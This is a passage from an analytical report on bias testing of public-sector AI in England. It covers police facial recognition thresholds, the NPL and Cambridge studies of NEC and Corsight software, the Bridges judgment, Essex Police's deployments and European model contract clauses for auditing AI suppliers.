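The government published its first guidance on AI for both adults' and children's social care in England, the Department for Education's non-statutory *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), on 20 November 2026. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), illustrates the benefits with a pilot in Swindon that cut administrative time by 63 per cent, but gives no results on bias. The pilot also shortened the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30, which may leave social workers less opportunity to notice something a summary has left out.

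Staff cuts could have the same effect. In November 2026, Worcestershire County Council was considering an AI tool that could help replace more than 20 social care jobs (Eichler, 2026, *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*). Under the equality duty, a council that saves money this way must still consider the effect on women and disabled people.

Councils could run paired tests themselves without knowing which model a product uses, because they only need to enter two versions of a record and compare the summaries. Rickman has published the code and the invented case notes, so a first test would not require real records. But a supplier can replace the model at any time, so a council also needs a contract that requires the supplier to disclose the model version and retest after updates.

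## The Police National Database: a known disparity and the choice of threshold

Retesting a system helps only if someone acts on the results. In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the software they use to search custody photographs was more likely to produce false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but lowered it again the next month because searches were producing fewer leads. The public did not learn of the test results until December 2025.

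### How a search works

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone at a station. Officers can search it with a picture of an unknown person (the probe), usually from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Software from the company Cognitec scores the photographs for similarity to the probe and lists the best candidates above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test results, forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator checks the candidates. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and should look for other evidence before acting on it.

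Police call this retrospective facial recognition, because they search after the event. Live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist, need separate tests.

A false match harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the unknown person in the probe image. The database includes many people whom police never charged with a crime, as Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. The software mostly confuses people of the same sex and ethnic group, so if it makes more mistakes with pictures of Black women, most of the people it wrongly lists for those pictures will also be Black women.

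### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

Suppose police search for someone whose photograph is not in the database. The software should return an empty list, which it does only if every photograph in the database scores below the threshold. Photographs of different people may score higher in one group than in another, for example because the software is worse at telling that group's faces apart.

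In this invented example, the highest score in each search follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06, centred on 0.62 for group A and 0.68 for group B.

| Threshold | False matches per 10,000 searches, group A | False matches per 10,000 searches, group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 1,587 | 5,000 | 3.2 |
| 0.74 | 228 | 1,587 | 7.0 |
| 0.80 | 13 | 228 | 17 |
| 0.86 | 0.3 | 13 | 43 |

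Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups and narrows the difference between them, but it increases the ratio. A tester who looked only at the ratio would conclude that the highest threshold was the least fair, even though it gives group B nearly 5,000 fewer false matches than the lowest threshold.

The chance of a false match also rises with the size of the database. If each comparison has an independent probability f of a false match, a search of N photographs produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. When f is one in ten million, this probability is 1.8 per cent for 180,000 photographs and 85 per cent for 19 million.

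### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, in winter 2023. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 people aged 12 to 76, whom the Metropolitan Police recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. The testers added a custody-style photograph of each person to about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

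They then searched this collection with other pictures of the same people, including selfies and smartphone photographs. They measured the true positive identification rate in 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the collection, and the false positive identification rate in 3,914 searches for people whose photograph they had left out.

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
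|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, white | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| True positives, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

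At a threshold of 0.80, almost all the false matches for Black people were for women, so testing by race alone would have hidden much of the problem. The false match rate was also higher for younger people, at 5.2 per cent for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1 per cent for those aged 42 and over.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the racial gap at a threshold of 0.80, but the size of the ratio is very uncertain. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, which suggests that only one white person's pictures produced any false matches. News reports have said that the software makes almost 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for white women, a figure that depends on this very small number of people. If one more white woman had produced false matches at a similar rate, the ratio would have been about 50. The rate for Black women is more certain, with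 a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 15 per cent.

At 0.85, the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but a disparity in misses appeared. The software found 98 per cent of the Asian people in the collection, 91 per cent of the white people and only 87 per cent of the Black people. When police are looking for a suspect, a miss does not put an innocent person under suspicion, though it may leave the victim's case unsolved. Police also use the tool to identify missing and dead people, where the higher miss rate would disadvantage Black people and their families.

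The mix of people police search for also affects who is wrongly listed. NPL calculated who would be the top wrong candidate, at a threshold of 0.70, if the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as arrests. Black women would appear in about 1 per cent of the probe images but make up 9 per cent of the wrong candidates. Asian men would appear in 7 per cent of the images and make up 27 per cent of the wrong candidates. White men would appear in 69 per cent of the images and make up 29 per cent of the wrong candidates, which would still be the largest share.

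None of these figures measures how often real searches go wrong. NPL used mostly clear pictures, whereas police often have only a poor CCTV image. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test collection and has a different mix of people.

### How police raised and lowered the threshold

Testing had shown disparities before the 2024 results. The Home Office updated the software in 2021 and tested it the following year. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the updated software found seven times as many correct matches as before, but that the test also showed more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups.

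After learning of NPL's findings in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the NPCC reversed its decision the next month.

At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches without a candidate. That figure doesn't show how many useful leads police lost, because some of the missing candidates would have been the wrong person. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. The loss in real searches was probably greater, since a blurred picture of the right person tends to get a lower score. Police could have measured it by counting how many correct matches from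 past searches with a confirmed identification scored between the old and new thresholds, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

The NPCC's lead for the database said that the decision to return to the lower threshold "was not taken lightly", according to DESIblitz, and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. This is a serious argument, because a rapist whom the software misses may attack someone else. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, was not persuaded: "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Police could also have tried an intermediate threshold, or kept the lower one only for the most serious crimes.

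Using newer software was another option. The database uses a version from 2020, and Cognitec has released several updates since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold forces were using. However, the Home Office wrote in its summary that at the police's setting, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of test searches. In NPL's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap in false positives was large. The bias therefore probably arises at the setting police use every day, although the Home Office described it as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

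### Whether human checks solve the problem

The Home Office's main defence is that an operator and an investigator must both look at every match, so no decision rests on the software alone. After the tests, police reissued their training and guidance. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, although nobody knows how many people they questioned after a false match.

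Human checks can prevent many mistakes without removing the disparity. If operators rejected 95 per cent of false candidates in every group, the rates at 0.80 would fall from 5.5 to 0.28 per cent for Black people and from 0.04 to 0.002 per cent for white people, but the ratio between them would stay the same. Checking is also difficult because the operator sees the faces that the software found most similar out of 19 million. NPL did not test the operators. A test could give them candidate lists with known answers and compare their mistakes by group.

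The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the tool. Its report of 11 November 2026 found that some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. Others made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures showing several faces. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted, which exposes more people to false matches.

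Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by the face-recognition vendor CaraComp, which cites the inspection. Officers did not always record their searches, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none occurred. Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, responded that the police remained committed to using the technology responsibly.

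### Who knew about the bias

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias a week before the Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. By then, police chiefs had known about it for over a year. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reported that she also asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity".

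Meanwhile, in spring 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

Police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, were also critical. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". They objected that affected communities and leading figures in the sector had not been told.

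NPL's test was thorough enough to identify the disparity and show which settings reduced it. But a test protects people only if someone has to act on the results and outsiders can see them. The equality duty required police to consider the disparity but did not prescribe a threshold. While the results were secret, regulators and the people at risk could not challenge the decision to lower the threshold. A contract can help by requiring the parties to suspend or repair a system that fails a test.

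### The replacement and the proposed law

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia for a new national face-matching service, according to a separate Home Office *Summary* (2025). In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to start using the algorithm in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), dated 4 November, says that forces can roll it out "from next year".

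The November announcement calls the new algorithm "without bias". A year earlier, the Home Office claimed more carefully that it could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. A finding of no significant variation means little if the test was small. The old software also had settings with no significant difference in false positives, so the important questions are how many suspects the new software finds at such settings and whether forces will keep to them. More accurate software can still have very unequal error rates. In research that CaraComp cites, the best-performing system of March 2025 had a false match rate 358 times as high among women from West Africa who were over 65 as among men from Eastern Europe between the ages of 35 and 50.

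The ICO audited police forces in 2026 and by August had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) covers an audit of retrospective searches in Leicestershire. The ICO told forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

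The government plans to require independent bias testing by age, sex and race, and to create a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. These measures would address part of what went wrong in 2024, but the government did not promise in its announcement to publish test results. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He wanted the watchdog to have powers of audit and inspection, and asked who would decide whether a particular use of the technology was acceptable. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

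## Live facial recognition in South Wales and Essex: supplier evidence and independent tests

Live facial recognition scans everyone who walks past a camera and compares each face with a watchlist, unlike a search of the Police National Database. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force using this technology must find out for itself whether the software is biased. Essex Police bought its system after that ruling, but began live use with only the supplier's evidence and a short trial of its own. Two later independent studies seemed to contradict each other.

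### The Bridges judgment

*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) concerned trials in Cardiff of NeoFace, software made by the Japanese company NEC. Ed Bridges, a local civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that the force had breached the equality duty by failing to consider whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

The Court of Appeal agreed. South Wales Police had never tried to establish, either directly or through independent verification, that NeoFace was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. An expert witness for Bridges could not assess this without details of the photographs used to train the software, which NEC kept secret for commercial reasons. The judges found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not excuse the force, because the equality duty is "non-delegable". A public body can pay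 someone else to run a test but remains responsible for knowing whether the evidence is good enough.

The force pointed out that it was only running a trial and that an officer checked every match. The judges replied that the duty applies to trials too, and that officers also make mistakes when they compare faces. An officer had reviewed past alerts and seen no sign of bias, but the system had deleted the data of everyone who did not set off an alert. He could not calculate a false positive rate for women or for Black people because he did not know how many of them had walked past the cameras.

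The court did not find that NeoFace was biased. The force lost because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out.

### How the laboratory tests live cameras

According to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2023), the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding in August 2021 to test how accurate and fair facial recognition is in police use. NPL tested NeoFace for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, which by then had a later version than the one in the Bridges case.

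NPL used the same 401 people as in its test of the Police National Database. On five days in July and August 2022, they walked past police cameras on Oxford Street, at Piccadilly Circus and in central Cardiff, among about 132,000 members of the public. Each participant made about ten walks, each logged by scanning a barcode on their badge. This gave the software 3,988 chances to recognise or misidentify someone.

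NPL kept the video, so it could later run the same test on other software. Like the database test, this test measures correct recognition with the participants' photographs among about 180,000 custody photographs, and false alerts with the participants' photographs left out.

It then calculates a rate for each person and averages those rates within each group. Repeated walks by the same person are not independent evidence, because software that gets a face wrong once will probably get it wrong again.

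A watchlist of 180,000 is far longer than those police use in the street, but it produces enough false alerts to study. NPL scales the result down for shorter lists. If false alerts are rare, a list one-hundredth as long should produce about one-hundredth as many, while the rate of correct recognition hardly changes.

At a threshold of 0.6 or above, NeoFace made very few false alerts, and they did not differ significantly by race, age or sex. It recognised Black women less often than other people at 0.6, but ID Tech reports that NPL did not consider this difference significant either. At lower thresholds, differences between groups appeared. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had used a threshold of 0.55 in its ten trial deployments between 2016 and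 2019, and objected that the research should have come before those deployments.

### What Essex relied on when it bought its system

Essex Police chose Corsight software, supplied by Digital Barriers. Detective Superintendent Jennings (2026) explains in *Equality impact assessment* that no national standard or mandatory test existed at the time, so the force asked the supplier for independent evidence about bias. It received the results of two American tests from 2022.

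The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had measured how often the software wrongly judged photographs of two different people to show the same person. The rate was 0.0005 for white women, 0.0007 for Black men, 0.0010 for white men and 0.0011 for Black women. The gap between the highest and lowest rates, 6 in 10,000, was the smallest of any algorithm submitted at the time. But the rate for Black women was 2.2 times the rate for white women, well outside the four-fifths limit.

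These figures are weak evidence about use in the street. NIST compared photographs in pairs, while Essex compares each passing face with about 2,000 people. If every comparison had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match, 86 per cent of people not on the watchlist would set off an alert (1 − 0.999^2,000). Essex must therefore use a much stricter setting than the one in the NIST test, and the ratio between groups can change with the setting.

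Essex may also have installed a different version from the one NIST tested. NIST tested "Corsight_003", and NPL later tested "Apollo 4" for British police. Jennings does not state that Corsight_003 was the version Essex installed in 2024, two years after the NIST tests.

The second test, by the US Department of Homeland Security, measured how often the software correctly recognised people in busy conditions. It recognised 99.8 per cent of people overall and more than 99.3 per cent in every skin-tone group. Later, in Chelmsford, it recognised only about half of people.

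Essex Police made a more basic mistake in an earlier version of its impact assessment. It planned to use a threshold of 0.6 or above to keep false alerts fair, but that figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. NEC and Corsight calculate similarity differently, so a score of 0.6 from NEC's NeoFace has no fixed equivalent in Corsight's software. In *Essex Police did not conduct “detailed” testing of facial recognition* (2025), Big Brother Watch accused the force of relying on "shaky evidence".

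### The acceptance test and the first year

Before going live, Essex Police tested the system on 23 and 24 July 2024 by having police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities walk past the cameras. The test produced no false alerts at a threshold of 45 on Corsight's scale of 1 to 100, and the force set the threshold at 55 to be safer.

The value of a result like this depends on how many people walked past. If a test produces no errors in n independent attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. National police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. To show that a system met this limit, a force would need about 3,000 error-free attempts, and another 3,000 or so for each group it wanted to check separately. Jennings does not report the number of officers or walks.

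Essex Police began live use in August 2024. The first recorded false alert came on 19 October in Southend, where the cameras scanned 39,401 faces and officers approached someone who was not on the watchlist. The force had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person's photograph instead of the original.

Police then replayed that day's video at a threshold of 40. The software produced nine alerts instead of five, and the four new ones appeared to be correct. If so, the live system had found only four of at least eight wanted people who walked past.

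### Two studies of the same software

In February 2025 Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge tested the system in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) ran Corsight's software on its own 2022 videos in spring 2025. The table shows the results at Essex's threshold of 55. NPL's figures come from its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

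| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 actors, extras and police cadets |
| Setting | Live police cameras in Chelmsford | Video from London and Cardiff |
| Observations | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Correctly recognised | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black rate minus white rate | About 10 points | 3.2 points |
| Significant difference by ethnicity? | Yes | No |

Cambridge also found that the software recognised men more often than women. In NPL's test, the difference between men and women was 1.9 points and not statistically significant.

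The large difference in overall recognition probably comes from the setting. NPL's participants walked past in bright summer weather and had been told not to look down at their phones. NPL had taken their watchlist photographs the same day, with good lighting and a plain background, while a real watchlist may contain old or poor pictures. Even under these favourable conditions, the rate varied from 84 per cent on one day on Oxford Street to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus. Watchlist length is less likely to explain the difference in overall recognition, because it has little effect on correct recognition.

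Cambridge's result is therefore the better guide to how the system worked in Essex, at least in winter. NPL's result is more useful for comparing Corsight with NEC, because both companies' software processed the same videos.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

NPL's software test recognised 90.8 per cent of Black participants and 87.6 per cent of white participants, averaged over their walks. Each figure has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the standard error of the gap is

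√(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points.

The 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a recognition rate 6 points higher for Black people.

The study could easily have missed a real difference. With this standard error, NPL had only about a one in three chance (the test's power) of detecting a true gap of 3.2 points. For 80 per cent power, the true gap would have had to be about 6 points, or the test would have needed about three and a half times as many people.

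NPL found no significant difference in recognition rate when it tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together (p = 0.15). Black men had the highest rate, at 94.3 per cent, and white men the lowest, at 86.5 per cent. Taken on its own, this gap of nearly 8 points has an interval of about 3 to 13 points, which excludes zero, but picking out the highest and lowest groups after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence for a difference.

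Attendance may explain part of the gap. More Black participants came to Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, when the recognition rate was about 6 points higher than on the other days. If, for example, 60 per cent of Black participants and 30 per cent of white participants attended that day, this alone would create a gap of nearly 2 points. Comparing people who walked past on the same day would remove this effect.

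The two studies may also conflict less than the words "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Suppose similarity scores follow a bell curve, and Black participants score a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average. If the software recognises 50 per cent of white participants, it will recognise about 60 per cent of Black participants. If better conditions raise the white rate to 88 per cent, the rate for Black participants will be about 92 per cent. The same difference in scores would therefore produce a gap of about 10 points in poor conditions and 4 points in good ones, close to what the two studies found.

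The Cambridge result is also uncertain. About a quarter of its observations were of Black participants, which would mean fewer than 50 people if everyone walked past equally often. Treating repeated walks by the same person as independent would overstate the strength of the evidence.

In November 2025 the independent ethics committee that advises Essex's public services warned the force not to ignore either study. The committee suggested bringing the two research teams together to work out why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force later reported that it had used both studies.

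### Who is harmed by unequal recognition

In Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Bland says that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified "if you're Black". If 100 Black and 100 white people wanted for the same offence walked past, police might catch 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people.

The software would make enforcement depend partly on race. Some people may not see this as unfair, since everyone in the example is lawfully wanted and has no right to escape. White offenders would still have a better chance of avoiding arrest, and arrest figures would overstate the Black share of offending, as the arrest data behind COMPAS may have done.

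The difference in detection rates can also harm white people. Essex Police puts missing and vulnerable people on its watchlists, and a white child at risk would be less likely to set off an alert than a Black child.

NPL considers false alerts more serious than misses for the person concerned, which is reasonable, but unequal recognition still matters under the equality duty.

### Why four false alerts cannot show whether errors are equal

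By February 2026 Essex Police had recorded 4 false alerts from 2,586,230 faces scanned in 76 deployments, or about one per 650,000 faces. The force's website gives "more than 108,000" faces for the same deployments. The lower figure is hard to believe, because the cameras scanned over a third of that number in a single day in Southend.

A rate this low is good news for the public, but it reveals almost nothing about differences between groups. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who pass are Black, and the software is five times as likely to make a false alert for a Black person as for anyone else. Black people would then account for

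(5 × 0.05) ÷ (5 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 21 per cent of false alerts.

Even with a fivefold disparity, the chance that none of the four false alerts would involve a Black person is 0.79⁴, or 39 per cent. Essex would need about 25 false alerts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that disparity, which would mean scanning about 16 million faces at the same false-alert rate. It would also need to know the ethnic make-up of the crowds, which the system does not record.

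NPL's test has the same weakness at a threshold of 55. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, it produced only seven false alerts, from three people. The published averages imply that five came from one Black woman, one from a Black man and one from an Asian man. NPL warns that these numbers are too small to reveal a difference between groups.

At lower thresholds there are more errors to compare:

| Threshold | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
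|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts, Black women | 10.24% | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| False alerts, Black men | 3.14% | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| False alerts, white women | 0.24% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| False alerts, white men | 0.35% | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Correctly recognised, Black men | 99% | 97% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Correctly recognised, white men | 94% | 92% | 89% | 86% | 83% |

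The differences in false alerts are statistically significant at thresholds of 50 and below, but not at 55. The software is the same at every threshold, so the disparity most likely continues at 55, where errors are too rare to measure it.

Cambridge's evidence points the same way. Four of the six false matches it recorded involved Black people, who made up 23.8 per cent of the observations. If the matches were independent, at least four of the six would involve Black people by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But they may not have been independent, and the report called the finding "suggestive rather than conclusive", according to Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

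Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* nevertheless concludes that neither study found evidence that the software disproportionately misidentifies people. The force could more accurately have said that false alerts are so rare at its settings that even a large disparity would affect few people. With a watchlist of 1,800, NPL's results imply about one false alert per 57,000 people overall and one per 12,000 Black women. Both rates are far below the national limit of one in 1,000, although the second depends on a single participant.

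Even the relative risk of a false alert for Black and white people in Essex is unknown, because it depends on the ethnic makeup of the watchlist. NPL's test watchlist had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people. At a threshold of 45, Black participants in the test had about 29 times as many false alerts as white participants. If people are mistaken only for others of their own ethnicity, and a watchlist has 17 white people for every Black person, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. Essex cannot adjust the ratio in this way because it does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists.

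### The argument for a lower threshold

Cambridge recommended that Essex consider a threshold below 55, which it thought would still avoid false alerts. In NPL's tests, lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 narrowed the gap in recognition between Black and white men from about 8 points to 5, and the software found more wanted people from every group. But false alerts became seven times as common. Most of these alerts would involve Black people, and more innocent Black women would risk being stopped.

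This matters more when the watchlist is longer. With 1,800 people on the list and a threshold of 45, NPL predicts a false alert for about one in 2,000 Black women and, by its own criteria, considers the system fair. With 18,000 people, the rate would be about one in 200, and NPL considers the system unfair.

Essex asked Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, about the options for the threshold. He advised against setting it below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55, because police would then miss more people who are dangerous. Lowering it to 51 would find another 1.7 per cent of wanted people, but he doubted that this justified a 0.23 percentage point rise in false alerts.

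That last comparison appears to use the wrong watchlist size for Essex. NPL's figures show a rise as large as 0.23 percentage points only with 180,000 people on the list. With about 2,000, the rise would be around 0.0026 percentage points, or one extra false alert per 39,000 people scanned. The force may still prefer a threshold of 55, since wrongly stopping someone is serious, but a lower threshold would add far fewer false alerts than the quoted figure implies.

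### Two explanations for the pause

Essex stopped using its cameras on 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. On 18 August the system accepted a very small image file that it should have rejected. On 23 August it matched a better picture to someone who looked very similar, with a score of 55.19, only just above the threshold. On 26 August a side-on photograph of a missing child produced a false alert with a score of 75.46.

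In one part of the impact assessment, Jennings attributes the pause to these alerts. Elsewhere, the stated reason is to let the force respond to the Cambridge study, and the force gives the same reason in its separate account of its testing. Both explanations could be true, since the false alerts may have prompted the force to stop and the Cambridge findings may have kept it from restarting.

However, they need different remedies. Corsight changed the system to analyse a passing face only once it reaches a resolution of 60 pixels, up from 50, and to reject watchlist pictures in which the face is less than 100 pixels wide. These changes address poor images but may not prevent another error like the one on 26 August, when the file was more than twice the recommended size. A slightly higher threshold would not have helped either, because the score was far above 61, the highest level at which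 NPL saw any false alert. On its website, Essex Police attributes all four false alerts to poor-quality images, which does not match the descriptions in the impact assessment.

Corsight also altered the algorithm to address the Cambridge findings and told the force that it had reduced the disparity in recognition. Both independent studies tested the software before these changes, and Essex's list of evidence contains no independent test of the altered version. The force is therefore again relying on the supplier's claim, this time that the disparity has been reduced.

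### The regulator's audit

The data protection regulator audited Essex Police in November 2025, with the force's agreement, while its use of live facial recognition was paused. ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) lists the audit with the date 17 March 2026. The public learned of the pause when the results were published, almost seven months after the pause began.

The ICO found "reasonable" assurance that Essex's live facial recognition complied with data protection law, and "high" assurance for its retrospective searches. The ratings cover how the force managed personal data, including how it escalated and monitored the risks of bias, but not whether the software treats groups equally. The ICO also recommended that all forces routinely test for bias from a system's design, its training data or the people on the watchlist.

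### Resumption and quarterly monitoring

Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026, keeping the threshold at 55. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's announcement that the cameras had since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. Even at the earlier rate of four false alerts in 2.6 million faces, there would have been a 58 per cent chance of no false alerts, so this result does not show that the changes worked. The force's own results to June also list, without explanation, one "incorrect intervention" at a deployment with no incorrect alerts.

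On Cambridge's advice, Essex now reviews alerts, police interventions and outcomes every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. It had already checked its earlier deployments and found no disparity after an alert. But a review that starts with alerts leaves out the people the Cambridge finding concerns, who are wanted people who walked past unnoticed. The officer's analysis in the Bridges case also left out everyone who had not set off an alert.

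Recording the ethnicity, sex and age of everyone on the watchlist would help the force check for bias. If 10 per cent of the people on the list were Black but 20 per cent of correct alerts were for Black people, the force would have reason to investigate. The difference might still have an innocent cause, such as Black people on the list being more likely than others on it to live near the cameras.

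A better method is to send known people past the cameras. Essex Police's policy (2026) allows the force to put officers or staff on a "blue watchlist" and have them walk through the crowd during a deployment. The force would then know how many people the system should have recognised. It would need about 390 people in each group, each walking past once, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point gap between groups when recognition rates are around 50 per cent. Several walks per person would reduce that number, and the force could combine results from several quarters if the software and settings stayed the same.

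Essex also plans an independent review by Pete Fussey, the academic who criticised the decision to lower the threshold for the national database. In February 2026 the force had not yet agreed a date. The review will cover ethics, human rights and governance, so the altered software will still need a technical test.

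## Contract terms that secure continuing audit access

Essex Police has only its supplier's assurance that the altered face-recognition software treats groups more equally. Other public bodies that buy their systems can end up in the same position, because suppliers only have to give them the access that the law or the contract requires. Under the Bridges judgment, a British authority cannot use a supplier's secrecy as an excuse for not checking a system for bias. It therefore needs to agree on access before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale.

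### From Amsterdam's terms to the European clauses

The main European template is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), written for systems that could pose a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract, which deals with matters such as price and liability. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position.

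The clauses grew out of terms that Amsterdam wrote for its own suppliers. *Drafting standard clauses for the procurement of AI* (Naves, 2023) dates those terms to 2018, although NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems* describes work that began in late 2019. The city had a legal reason to act because, according to European Commission webinar slides (2021), the highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that public bodies must be able to explain how an algorithmic system reached a result. Naves, a Dutch technology lawyer, later combined parts of Amsterdam's terms with requirements from the proposed AI Act. The first European version came out in September 2023 and the current one in March 2025.

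Amsterdam's main idea was to separate the information a city needs to account for its decisions from the supplier's trade secrets. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT*, a draft of the city's terms, distinguishes between procedural and technical information. Procedural information covers the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, the risks identified and the choices the developers made. The supplier must provide it on request, and the city may publish it.

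Technical information includes the source code and training data. The city can demand it only for an audit. It must keep trade secrets confidential and normally has to destroy them afterwards. A supplier that does not want to show the city its source code can give it to an independent auditor the city appoints, but has to pay any extra cost. The city may publish the audit's conclusions even if they touch on confidential information.

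### What the European clauses require

The Commission's version is much longer than Amsterdam's. These are the parts that matter most for bias testing:

| Subject | What the supplier must do | What the buyer should add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test before delivery against measures and limits set in advance, in the buyer's own environment if asked | The fairness measures, groups and limits |
| Data | Examine the data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it | Regular tests of the system's results in use |
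| Documents | Hand over signed test reports, measures of potentially discriminatory effects, and accuracy for particular groups | The number of people tested in each group |
| Records | Build in automatic logs, keep them during the contract and hand them over at the end | A list of what each entry must contain |
| Correction | Immediately correct any breach of the clauses and inform the buyer | What happens to claimants in the meantime |
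| Audit | Provide information, staff for interviews and access to premises | Access to subcontractors and a test copy of the system |

The buyer can audit the system once per calendar year and in relation to any "substantial modification". It can appoint an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. If the audit finds defects, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for the supplier to fix them, and a supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in breach of contract. The buyer pays the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit shows that the supplier broke the clauses. The supplier must keep cooperating during any dispute over the fee.

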